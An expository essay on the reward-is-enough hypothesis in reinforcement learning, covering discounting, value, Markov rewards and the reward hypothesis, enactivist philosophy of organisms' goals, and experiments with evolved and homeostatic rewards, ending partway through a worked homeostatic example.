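# The reward-is-enough hypothesis and the objections to it

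## Reward, value and the claim that every goal is a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with learning by trial and error. A program acts, a number comes back, and over many attempts the program shifts towards the actions that bring larger numbers. That number is the reward. Four researchers in the field, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that one can understand intelligence, and the abilities that go with it (perception, language, social skill and so on), as serving the maximisation of reward. Arguments over this reward-is-enough hypothesis often run together three questions:

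1. Can a single number express every goal?
2. Does maximising such a number produce general intelligence?
3. If somebody else chose the number, can maximising it be a goal that the agent has?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Silver and colleagues use the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. That reward expresses the goal of winning at Go very well, and it made the program extremely strong at Go. But AlphaZero cannot hold a conversation or cross a room, so its success at Go leaves open the question about general intelligence. People at DeepMind decided to reward wins, and more wins would not settle whether winning is in any sense AlphaZero's own goal.

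### The loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in a series of steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns the next observation and a reward. The state is a description of the current situation; in the simplest case the observation includes all of it. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action, and the agent learns by changing its policy. The reward measures only how good the chosen action was, so the agent has to try other actions to find out which is best.

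A reward covers one step. The quantity to maximise is the return, the total over time, usually with later rewards counted for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent can take either 1 point now or 3 points two steps later. With γ = 0.9, the 3 points are worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43 now, so the agent should wait. With γ = 0.5, they are worth only 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75, so it should take the 1 point. The two options are worth the same when 3γ² = 1, at a γ of about 0.58. The rewards are the same in both cases but the best choice changes, so choosing γ is part of specifying the goal.

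In the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives two reasons for discounting. If the interaction never ends, an undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit, and discounting keeps it finite. Discounting also favours reaching rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step, in which case an agent with γ = 0.95 that acts ten times a second has a horizon of only about two seconds. Where the length of a task is fixed and known, as in a game with a set number of moves, γ can be 1.

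Value is the expected return from a state under a given policy. In the example with γ = 0.9, the starting state has a value of 1 under the policy "take the point" and 2.43 under the policy "wait". A policy with a smaller immediate reward can therefore have a higher value, as waiting does here even though it gives no reward at first. The value of a state equals the expected reward on the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. This relation is called the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. If we work backwards along the waiting route, the state just before the reward has a value of 3, the one before it 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the starting state 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43.

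An agent that does not know the layout in advance can learn these numbers from experience through temporal-difference learning. After each step, it moves its estimate for the state it left part of the way towards a target, which is the reward it got plus γ times its estimate for the state it reached. If its estimate is 3 for the last state and 0 for the middle one, the target for the middle state is 2.7. An agent that closes a tenth of the gap each time raises the middle estimate to 0.27 after one pass. Later passes raise it further and also raise the estimate for the starting state. In AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the 2021 proposal, described the value function of a Go program as "its intuitive sense of when it's winning and losing".

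### What makes a reward Markov

A state is Markov if, given that state and the agent's action, knowing the earlier history would not change the probabilities of the next state and reward. A single photograph of a ball in flight is not a Markov state because it does not show the ball's speed or direction. Two photographs taken in quick succession give a much better estimate of both. Including the whole past in the state always makes it Markov, as Murphy points out, but an agent that runs for a long time cannot store all of that history.

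A Markov reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. For example, suppose a cleaning robot should earn a point only the first time it cleans each room on a given night. If the state records only where the robot is and what it can see, and a clean kitchen gets dirty again by midnight, the state doesn't show whether the robot has already cleaned the kitchen that night, so no Markov reward function can award the points correctly. Adding a checklist of the rooms cleaned that night to the state makes a correct Markov reward function possible.

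Much therefore depends on what the state includes, and for many goals that people care about, the obvious state contains too little information. Murphy holds that in general the reward will have to be non-Markovian, and gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft told to shear a sheep for wool. A single video frame often does not show whether the agent has done this, so its developers trained a separate model to score the last several frames against the instruction.

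Any goal that comes with a score for whole histories can be turned into a reward that depends on the past. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines this reward as r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h), where h is the history so far, t is the newest step, h·t is the history with that step added, and u is the score. The reward for a step is the amount by which it raises the score. Computing it may require a complete memory of everything that has happened, which neither a limited agent nor a limited observer has. The proofs that some tasks cannot be expressed as rewards concern Markov rewards, so they do not apply to a reward of this kind.

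### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning draws the line between an agent and its environment further in than the skin, where most people would put it. Silver and colleagues count only the decision-making part as the agent and everything else as environment, including the body if there is one. In their example of a squirrel, the brain is the decision-making system, so the paws and stomach belong to the environment, along with the trees.

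The reward also comes from outside the agent. Formally, it is a special observation, a single number that a signal in the environment emits at every step to measure progress towards a goal. So a squirrel's hunger, which we would naturally think of as part of the squirrel, reaches the agent from the environment.

Engineers use this convention because they treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. A robot's controller can send a voltage to a motor, but it cannot directly set how the arm responds, so the arm is part of the environment. If the agent could set its own reward at will, there would be no task left, since it could give itself the maximum reward and do nothing else.

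Where the reward is computed is a matter of convention, and practice varies. In one of Murphy's diagrams, the agent computes its rewards internally by comparing its state with its goal. A few pages later, he defines the Markov decision process (the standard mathematical model of the agent-environment loop) so that the environment sends the reward. Return and value are calculated the same way in both cases.

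The choice does affect how people hear the claim that goals are rewards. In his lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton put the common reaction as "A single number? From outside the mind!?" and listed goals that seem too grand for it, such as raising a family or saving the planet. The reaction contains two complaints, one about what a single number can express and the other about whose goal it is if it comes from outside the mind. A richer signal, such as a list of ten numbers, would not answer the second complaint.

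Bowling and colleagues distinguish between subjective and objective goals. A goal is subjective when the agent can work out the reward from its own observations, so that whoever holds the preferences also does the maximising. It is objective when a designer has a purpose in mind and a separate learning agent pursues it, as happens in most engineering. This distinction explains where the preferences come from, but not what it takes for an agent to have a goal. Sutton addressed that question in a short piece of 2016, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*, a page of reading notes. Sutton asked whether a thermostat is trying to achieve anything and, borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, answered that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to understand its behaviour that way. On this view, AlphaZero has the goal of winning if thinking of it that way helps someone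 predict its moves, regardless of who wrote the reward. Anyone who thinks a goal has to matter to the system that has it will find this account inadequate.

### From animal learning to the reward hypothesis

The word "reward" comes from the study of animals. In his 1911 version of the law of effect, the psychologist Edward Thorndike held that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in a situation if satisfaction follows it. B. F. Skinner made this principle central to behaviourism, the programme of explaining behaviour by its outward causes and consequences. Sutton studied animal learning before he worked on machines, and in the AIhub interview he said it was amazing that AI had once had no place for learning by reward and penalty.

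Early AI researchers defined a goal as a state of the world rather than as a reward to maximize. In the typical problem, as Sutton recounts, a program started from one arrangement of blocks on a table and had to find a sequence of moves guaranteed to lead to another. Such a goal is easy to turn into a reward. If the agent loses one point for every move until the blocks reach the target arrangement, the policy with the highest return gets them there in the fewest moves. Turning a reward into a goal state is harder. For example, keeping a kitchen clean without waking the baby has no final arrangement to aim at, but a reward can give weights to cleanliness and quiet so that the agent can trade one against the other.

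The mathematics comes from economics and control theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, the person chooses as if maximising average utility, where utility is a number assigned to each outcome. Picking the policy with the highest expected return is an instance of this principle, as Murphy notes, but it also requires the score for a whole outcome to be the sum of rewards received step by step.

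Reward in reinforcement learning descends from two different concepts. Thorndike's satisfaction is an event that changes what the animal does next, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility only summarizes preferences that somebody already has and causes nothing. Reinforcement learning uses one number for both purposes, and some of the later disagreement comes from readers who have only one of them in mind.

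Sutton's reward hypothesis, stated in 2004, holds that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected "cumulative sum" of a "received scalar signal", the reward. "Scalar" means that the signal is a single number rather than a list. "Cumulative" means that the total over the long run matters, and "expected" means averaging over luck, so two policies with the same average return count as equally good even if one is far riskier. "Received" means that the signal comes from outside the part of the agent that decides. The looser phrase "well thought of" makes the hypothesis a claim about how goals can usefully be described, and leaves open whether people or animals have such a number in their heads.

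Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, call it "Sutton and Littman's reward hypothesis", after Richard Sutton and their co-author Michael Littman, a computer scientist who taught it in a 2017 lecture. The hypothesis also appears in the field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, where it justifies stating a task as a reward signal. A student who learns the subject from that book learns the hypothesis along with the definitions, and may never notice that it is a hypothesis. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) make a similar complaint in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, where they list it among three dogmas that have shaped the modern field.

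In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) objects to the hypothesis's intellectual origins, tracing reward maximisation to *Homo economicus*, the self-interested calculator of economic models, and finding a large overlap with radical behaviourism. On behaviourism, Sutton says in the AIhub interview that behaviourists refused to talk about what goes on inside the mind, while reinforcement learning is almost entirely about that. This is fair about the methods, since a strict behaviourist would not allow an inner quantity such as a value function. It is less convincing about the reward, which still comes from outside, much as the food did in Skinner's experiments. Even so, doubtful origins would not make the hypothesis false.

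### Two hypotheses with similar names

The reward hypothesis is the claim that rewards can represent every goal. The reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns the abilities that arise, without anyone asking for them, when an agent pursues any one of those goals. The two are easy to mistake for versions of one idea, which Silver and colleagues warn against in a footnote. Abel and Herrmann (2025) present them one after the other in *Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture.

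Sutton's 2004 hypothesis that rewards can express every goal and the 2021 reward-is-enough hypothesis could each be true without the other. If someone found a human purpose that no reward can capture, that would not count against the 2021 claim, because a squirrel that maximises relief from hunger might still need perception, memory and planning to do it. Sutton's hypothesis would stand, but the reward-is-enough hypothesis would be in doubt, if rewards can express every goal but the agents that maximise them turn out to be narrow specialists, each good at its own task and useless at others.

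The claim that every goal is a reward and the reward-is-enough hypothesis support each other if one adds a definition of intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called it the "computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If that is right, and every goal is a reward, then a machine that could maximise any reward would have all of intelligence. Bowling and colleagues therefore conclude that solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building AI. "Solving" here means being able to maximise any reward, whereas "Reward is enough" (2021) requires only one, fairly ordinary reward, provided that the environment is rich enough.

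Language is an example of the difference. If a designer rewards an agent for every grammatical sentence, an agent that maximises this reward will produce grammatical sentences. That claim is nearly trivial, and Silver and colleagues say they intend a much stronger one. Their kitchen robot is rewarded only for cleanliness. If it comes to understand speech, it does so because listening to the people in the house helps it predict the next mess.

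## How enactivists explain an organism's goals, from 1966

Enactivism is the view that cognition is the activity of a living, self-maintaining body engaged with its surroundings. On this view, an organism's goals come from the work it has to do to stay in existence. A hungry squirrel, for example, will die if it finds no food, but a dirty floor doesn't threaten the kitchen robot, whose reward stands in for the wish of the people in the house to have a clean floor. Enactivists had worked out most of this account well before *Reward is enough* appeared in 2021.

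### Metabolism and concern

The account goes back to *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) by Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had studied under Martin Heidegger. In wartime letters to his wife, the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, Jonas had already described a living thing as an organising form that "has itself for a goal" and survives only by constantly changing its material.

Jonas's argument starts from metabolism, the exchange of matter between an organism and its surroundings. A stone stays the same stone because it consists of the same material. An organism keeps replacing its material and lasts only as long as the replacement continues. Its form, meaning the way its parts are organised, persists, but the organism itself has to maintain that form in new material. This makes it free of any particular molecule but completely dependent on getting more matter. Because the organism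 exists only through its own activity, which can fail at any time, Jonas concluded that its existence is a concern to it.

Hverven and Netland (2021) explain in *Projection or encounter?* that Jonas was using the word to adapt Heidegger's term *Sorge*, a practical engagement with things that usually goes on without conscious awareness, so it does not mean worry here. For Jonas, an organism's goal is for the process of life to continue. The goal can't be the last state of that process, because that state is death.

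In the 1940s, the founders of cybernetics, the study of control by feedback, had counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful in its own right. Weber and Varela (2002) point out in *Life after Kant* that Jonas thought describing an organism in terms of regulation could not go far enough. The torpedo corrects its course well, but hitting the ship does nothing to keep the torpedo going.

Jonas's evidence that a bacterium has any concern comes partly from human experience. We know what striving is because we do it, and even someone who argues that purposes are an illusion has the purpose of convincing people. He thought it implausible that purpose began with human beings, since we descend from other organisms. The philosopher Renaud Barbaras objects that this is projection. Seen from outside, metabolism is chemistry, and the chemistry gives us no grounds for adding a striving that we know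 only from our own case. Hverven and Netland reply that Jonas never tried to derive striving from a chemical description. He relied on our experience of living bodies, and held that natural scientists leave purposes out as a matter of method, not because they have discovered that there are none.

That reply allows that bacteria might have purposes, but doesn't show that they do. The argument from evolution also creates a problem for Jonas, who held that purpose began with the first cell. If gradual descent makes it implausible that purpose began suddenly with humans, a gradual origin of life should make it implausible that it began suddenly with the first cell.

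### Systems that produce themselves

Jonas lacked a biological theory of how a thing can keep producing itself. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, biologists in Santiago, Chile, supplied one in the early 1970s and called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which continually regenerate the network and set the system apart as a distinct unit. In a living cell, the standard example, the metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals of the metabolism from drifting apart. If either fails, the other soon fails too. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars and somebody else has to build and repair it.

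This definition doesn't mention goals, and the original theory explicitly did without them. Weber and Varela introduced them three decades later, drawing on a problem in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790). Kant called an organism a natural purpose because it is both cause and effect of itself, as when a tree grows the leaves that feed it. He thought that human minds have to see organisms this way, but that we cannot know whether nature really contains purposes. Weber and Varela answer that autopoiesis explains how an organism can physically be both cause and effect of itself, so purpose can be a real feature of the organism.

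Enactivists find two forms of purpose in an organism. The first is that it maintains its own identity. The second is sense-making, the activity of giving significance to its surroundings according to how they help or hinder that maintenance. Weber and Varela therefore distinguish an organism's environment, the physical impacts it receives, from its world, which consists of those impacts as they affect its survival.

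In *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) argue that organisms, unlike the water cycle, have purposes because of how they maintain themselves. In an organism, structures such as membranes steer the flow of matter and energy. Each of these structures depends on the others for its upkeep, and the organism could not exist without their steering. In the water cycle, outside conditions are enough to keep the water moving.

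Gambarotto and Mossio use the same idea to distinguish organisms from artefacts. An artefact also exists because of what it does, but only because somebody else makes it for that reason. For example, people keep building kitchen robots because the robots clean kitchens. Gambarotto and Mossio call an artefact's purpose extrinsic and an organism's purpose intrinsic.

### What makes sugar food

A bacterium such as *E. coli* finds sugar by comparing the current concentration with that of the recent past. It tends to keep swimming in the same direction while the concentration is rising, but soon tumbles and sets off in a new, random direction when it falls. As a result, the bacterium drifts unevenly up the gradient.

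Sucrose has the same chemistry whether or not a bacterium is there, and that chemistry alone does not make it food. In a passage that Weber and Varela quote, Varela wrote that there is "no food significance in sucrose" except when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to keep itself going. Food is therefore a relation between a molecule and a metabolism, and a microbe that lacked the enzymes to break sucrose down could starve while surrounded by it. The bacterium does not decide what counts as food either, since what it can use depends on how the molecules behave.

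The standard of success comes from the same relation. A swim up the gradient succeeds if it brings the bacterium what its metabolism needs to keep rebuilding the cell, whether or not any observer or designer counts it as success. Enactivists call this intrinsic normativity, meaning standards that arise from a system's own organisation. The bacterium can make mistakes by this standard. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot metabolise. Those swims are wasted effort relative to the cell's needs, even though its sensors and motors are working normally.

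A biologist might instead say that natural selection set the standard, because bacteria with good sugar sensors left more descendants. Gambarotto and Mossio accept that selection helps to explain the form of organisms, but they argue that it cannot be the source of the struggle to exist, because selection can work only if organisms are already struggling.

### Better and worse

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that autopoiesis alone cannot explain why a bacterium running low on food would turn round while there is still time. The network either keeps regenerating itself or it doesn't, so a well-fed bacterium and one that will starve in five minutes are equally autopoietic. The distinction between alive and dead therefore doesn't explain why running low is worse for the bacterium than being full.

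Di Paolo added adaptivity to fill this gap. An organism can survive only within a certain range of conditions. When an adaptive system nears the edge of that range, it distinguishes tendencies that are taking it closer to the edge from those taking it away, and acts to reverse the dangerous ones.

Suppose a cell's survival depends only on its energy reserve, E, and the cell dies when E reaches 0. It has 10 units left and burns 2 a minute, so with no sugar coming in it will die in five minutes. If it moves to a spot where it absorbs 3 units a minute, E rises by 1 a minute. An adaptive cell responds to a fall in E before E reaches 0. A cell that ignored the fall would be just as alive for the moment, but it would not behave differently in better and worse conditions.

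Di Paolo concluded that sense-making requires both autopoiesis and adaptivity. Together they allow for conditions that vary by degree, such as health, fatigue and stress. Adaptivity also helps distinguish an organism from a candle flame, which similarly keeps its shape while wax and oxygen pass through it. Hverven and Netland note that nothing so far suggests that flames adaptively regulate their interactions with their surroundings. A flame running out of wax, for example, does nothing to find more.

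Later enactivists also stress precariousness, which means that a system's processes would stop if its own activity did not sustain them. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) call such developments extensions of the original theory of autopoiesis, and "perhaps even departures" from it. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that metabolism can explain the origin of norms, but that adaptivity also requires a regulatory subsystem partly independent of the metabolism it regulates.

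Barrett, who has traced how enactivists use the idea of value, is less sure that adaptivity was what the theory lacked. In the original theory, norms only ruled things out, so anything an organism survived was acceptable. Weber and Varela's idea of value seems to go further, but Barrett finds it ambiguous and thinks the work on adaptivity doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Some animals seem to have goals that a norm of self-preservation can't easily explain. A mother octopus, for instance, stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch.

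### From organisms to machines

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions for being an agent:

1. **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, so an observer does not have to decide where it begins and ends.
2. **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is, at least some of the time, the source of what goes on between it and its surroundings. A bacterium meets this condition when it swims, but drifting on a current would not be enough.
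3. **Normativity.** The system regulates this activity according to a norm of its own, so the activity can succeed or fail. A muscle spasm starts inside the body but is not an attempt at anything.

Sutton, following Dennett, would say a thermostat has a goal if observers found it useful to describe it that way. Under the 2009 conditions, it has no goal, because a manufacturer assembled its parts and whoever turned the dial set the norm. But the conditions do not require any particular chemistry, and Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde did not restrict agency to living organisms.

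Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied the same ideas to machines in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009). They addressed embodied AI, which tries to get intelligent behaviour from robots with bodies and sensors in real surroundings. Froese and Ziemke argued that having a body is not enough, and proposed two design principles. The system must be able to generate its own identity as a system, and to regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its own viability. These principles draw on the biological ideas of self-production and adaptivity.

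Roboticists already gave robots preferences by installing a value system, a module that marks some outcomes as good and others as bad and adjusts the robot's behaviour to match. Froese and Ziemke objected that the designer chooses the marks and that the robot's existence does not depend on them. A designer could reverse them, so that collisions counted as good and open floor as bad, and it would still be the same robot, only behaving differently. The values mean something to the designer but are arbitrary for the robot. Critics have since made the same argument about reward in reinforcement learning.

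A robot that looks for a charger when its power runs low comes a little closer to what Froese and Ziemke wanted. But its circuits stay intact when the battery is flat, and someone can start it again a week later, whereas a starved bacterium eventually falls apart.

Froese and Ziemke granted that an engineer who only wants a working robot need not worry about any of this, but it matters to people who want to model natural agency. If a goal written into a machine remains the designer's goal, they can only set up conditions in which a self-producing system might form, and then accept whatever that system needs.

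### Whether norms need a community

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015), in *Enactivism, action and normativity*, admire much of enactivism but deny that a bacterium can establish or follow a norm. They draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. When we say that a child has counted correctly, we are judging what the child did against a standard, not reporting a further fact that a camera could have recorded. Likewise, when we say that a bacterium is searching for sugar, we are interpreting its movements, and on this argument no amount of information about its metabolism would turn that interpretation into a description.

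Heras-Escribano and colleagues also argue that a creature follows a norm only if it can realise that it has gone wrong, which requires grasping that what seems right may not be right. A two-year-old who repeats a swear word does not grasp this, so we cannot judge the child by the norms of politeness. People come to understand the difference when others train them in shared practices. After that they can follow norms alone. Robinson Crusoe, for example, can name the trees on his island and stick to the names, and another person could in principle check whether he has. A bacterium has had no such training. They stress that the problem therefore already arises with the bacterium, before enactivists try to extend their account to promises and laws.

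Gambarotto and Mossio place enactivism between those who explain the mind entirely by mechanical processes such as natural selection and those who reserve it for the human "space of reasons", the practice of giving and asking for reasons. In their view, agency begins with biological organisation, and a full mind grows out of biological agency without being reducible to it. Hverven and Netland reply to philosophers who think that purpose arrives with language. They argue that language cannot explain as much as this view requires, and that the view puts too wide a gap between humans and other living things.

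Part of the dispute comes from the word "norm". Heras-Escribano and colleagues are right that bacteria have no norms if a norm is a rule that someone can understand, break and be corrected for breaking. But if a norm is only a condition that makes things go better or worse for a system, starvation is bad for a bacterium even if no one has taught it a rule. Their point about facts is harder to answer. The cell falls apart without food, but more biochemistry will not explain why falling apart should count as failure. An enactivist will say that the cell is acting to hold itself together, and a critic can reply that calling this something the cell does is already an interpretation.

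### Whether the norm guides the behaviour

Even if a bacterium has norms, it might meet them by luck, or because its ancestors happened to behave in a way that worked. A norm guides behaviour only if the difference between better and worse affects what the organism does now.

Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert separated establishing norms from following them in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2014), using a simple model of a metabolism. The model has two quantities, the concentration of a set of self-catalysing chemicals and the amount of food. Some combinations allow the metabolism to persist, but others lead to collapse unless more food arrives. For each failing combination, they calculated the smallest steady increase in food that would rescue the metabolism. They call the resulting map a normative field, and it shows how badly off the system is at each point.

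The map reflects real consequences for the system, but the system may be unable to detect them. Humans cannot sense radiation, for example, but a lethal dose is still bad for us. The individual in the model behaves roughly in line with the map, because it acts to increase its food whenever it can. But Barandiaran and Egbert had to add that tendency themselves, because it did not arise from the metabolism. They acknowledge that such an individual follows its norms blindly. This is uncomfortable for enactivists, because it resembles the gap that Froese and Ziemke found between a robot and the value system its designer installed.

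Barandiaran and Egbert suggest that the gap closes if the processes that establish the norm affect the mechanisms that produce behaviour. A bacterium would meet this condition if the state of its metabolism, as well as its sugar sensors, influenced when it turned.

Without such a condition, it is easy to see norms where there may be none. James Dixon and colleagues placed metal beads in a shallow dish of oil and applied 26,000 volts. Within a minute the beads had joined into a branching tree. Such trees repair themselves when damaged, move towards sources of charge and change shape to get round obstacles. Their tendency towards states in which energy dissipates faster may be enough to explain this behaviour, though an onlooker could easily think they were trying to survive. To credit the bacterium with a goal but not the beads, enactivists need to show how the upkeep of a real cell steers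 its swimming, and they have not finished doing so.

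## Rewards set by evolution and by bodily need, from 1991

Usually a designer writes the reward that a reinforcement learner maximises. Some researchers have instead let evolution produce it, so that agents inherit a reward function shaped by what helped earlier generations survive. Others calculate the reward from the state of the agent's body, so that eating earns a reward when the agent is short of energy.

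### Inherited evaluation

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman, then at the telephone research company Bellcore, published a simulation in which agents inherit their standards of good and bad. The agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. An agent that runs out of energy dies, and one that stores enough can reproduce. Genes spread if the agents carrying them live long enough to reproduce, and Ackley and Littman wrote no formula for fitness.

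Each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network turns what the agent senses into a number for how good its situation is, and its inherited weights stay fixed for the agent's life. The action network chooses moves. Its weights are also inherited, but learning adjusts them using the change in evaluation from one step to the next. Suppose the evaluation is 0.2 on open ground and 0.5 beside a plant. Moving to the plant produces a signal of +0.3, which makes the agent more likely to repeat that move in similar situations. An agent that inherited the opposite evaluations would learn to avoid plants and would probably starve before reproducing.

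Natural selection alone gives very little feedback. Ackley told Kevin Kelly, who describes the work in *Out of Control*, that he had looked for the "dumbest, least informative teacher" and found it in death. An organism dies only once, and its death does not show which of thousands of moves was the mistake, whereas an inherited evaluation gives feedback after every move.

Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest before dying out, followed closely by those with only learning. Populations with only evolution did far worse. Early in a run, nearly all agents inherited a liking for food, but their inborn behaviour towards it varied. Later, nearly all agents approached food from birth, and their liking for it varied. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which learned behaviour becomes innate over generations.

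Once good behaviour is innate, a faulty evaluation does less harm. Ackley and Littman called this shielding, because the innate behaviour protects the faulty evaluation from natural selection. An evolved reward can therefore drift away from what keeps the agent alive. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argued that an animal's system for evaluating its actions must evolve along with the actions.

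The original paper reported no statistical tests and left out many of its settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each type of agent, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps. Populations with neural networks lasted 1,075 steps on average with both learning and evolution, 1,015 with learning alone and 837 with evolution alone. The order matches the 1991 result, but adding evolution to learning gained only about 60 steps, and evolution alone did worse than moving at random (864 steps). The trials may have been too short for evolution to have much effect, since the earlier reports of shielding and the Baldwin effect came from runs of more than three million steps. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of graded if–then rules still helped more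 than evolution did, with agents lasting 1,149 steps with learning alone.

### The optimal reward problem

Satinder Singh, who later co-wrote *Reward is enough*, made a general problem out of evolved reward with two colleagues. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the number an agent learns from, its reward, from the number that says how well its life went, its fitness. The optimal reward function is the one whose learner achieves the highest fitness on average:

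optimal reward = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here r is a candidate reward function, h is the life history of an agent that learns from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. E is the average over chance and over the environments the agent might face. The agent never sees F. During its life it searches for a policy that gets high reward under r, while evolution, or a researcher, searches across many lives for a better r. Singh and colleagues expected the best reward function to reflect what all the environments have in common, and each agent to learn the details of its own environment.

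They tested this with an agent that needs food and water. It lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners vary from one environment to the next but stay the same throughout the agent's life. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, which adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to its fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty. After it drinks, it has a one-in-ten chance at each step of becoming thirsty again.

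Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one produced the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An agent with this reward learned to go back and forth between food and water. When hungry, it received 0.04 less per step if it was also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone included such a penalty, and fitness peaked when it was 0.04. The size mattered because some other reward functions made relief from thirst so valuable that agents drank plenty but ate too little.

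An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle learn that drinking helps, because its value estimate for drinking would gradually rise to reflect the food it later eats. But fitness is measured over the agent's whole life, including the hungry period before it has learned this. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in the 2010 journal version, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, that rewarding fitness directly would be enough if the agent had unlimited time in an unchanging environment, a full description of its state and an algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy. The best reward differs from fitness because it makes up for what a particular agent lacks.

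In a second experiment, a simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it can detect only when it is on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans with a model of its world, but the model is built on the false assumption that the current observation contains everything relevant. It therefore predicts food where the bird has found food before, and the bird gets stuck. Rewarding the bird only for eating expressed the researchers' goal most directly, but over 10,000 steps a bird with that reward caught 1.09 worms on average, fewer than the 60.5 caught by a bird that moved at random. The bird with the best reward caught 408.7. That reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird had not done recently, so the bird kept checking the corridors in turn.

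Singh and colleagues also gave agents boxes that held no food for the first half of their lives. The best reward made a half-open box slightly less unpleasant than a closed one to a hungry agent. Agents spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, which looks like play, and could eat as soon as food appeared. Singh and colleagues concluded that rewards for play and food differ only in how directly they relate to reproductive success. In 2006, the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels had made a similar argument about people. They argued that someone who fully understood the world would do best by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible, but that it helps anyone else to value eating and sex directly.

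These results conflict with the advice in Sutton and Barto's textbook that a reward should specify what the designer wants achieved and not how to achieve it. A penalty for thirst gives the agent information about how to achieve the goal. Barto and his colleagues still consider the advice sound for designers who are guessing at a reward, since an agent can learn to collect rewards for subgoals without ever reaching the main goal. They avoided guessing by testing thousands of candidate rewards (54,000 in the boxes experiment), which is rarely practical outside a small simulation.

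The search also leaves choices to the designer. Singh and colleagues defined fitness as food eaten, and a different measure would have led to a different reward. Ackley and Littman set no such measure, but they wrote the rules of their world. In the 2026 version, for example, a move uses 0.3 units of energy and a full store holds 100, so an agent that starts with a full store and finds no food can make about 333 moves. Numbers like these determine whether a liking for plants is useful.

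### Reward as relief of a need

A meal is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one, but a fixed reward for food doesn't reflect this. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that outcomes are rewarding because they reduce a bodily need, or drive. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) expressed this idea mathematically in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Homeostasis means keeping internal conditions, such as temperature and blood sugar, within the narrow limits that life requires.

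They describe the body as a list of variables, each with a set point, its ideal level. Drive is the distance of the body from its set points:

D(H) = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

H is the current state of the body, h₁ is the level of the first variable and s₁ is its set point. The numbers n and m control how sharply drive rises as the body gets further from its set points. The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it brings:

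r = D(H) − D(H + K)

K is the change that the outcome makes to the body. Suppose energy is the only variable, its set point is 10, and n = m = 1, so that drive is just the distance from the set point. An animal at level 4 has a drive of 6. If it eats three units of food, it reaches level 7, its drive falls to 3 and it gets a reward of +3. An animal at level 9 has a drive of 1. The same meal takes it to level 12, where its drive is 2, so its reward is −1.

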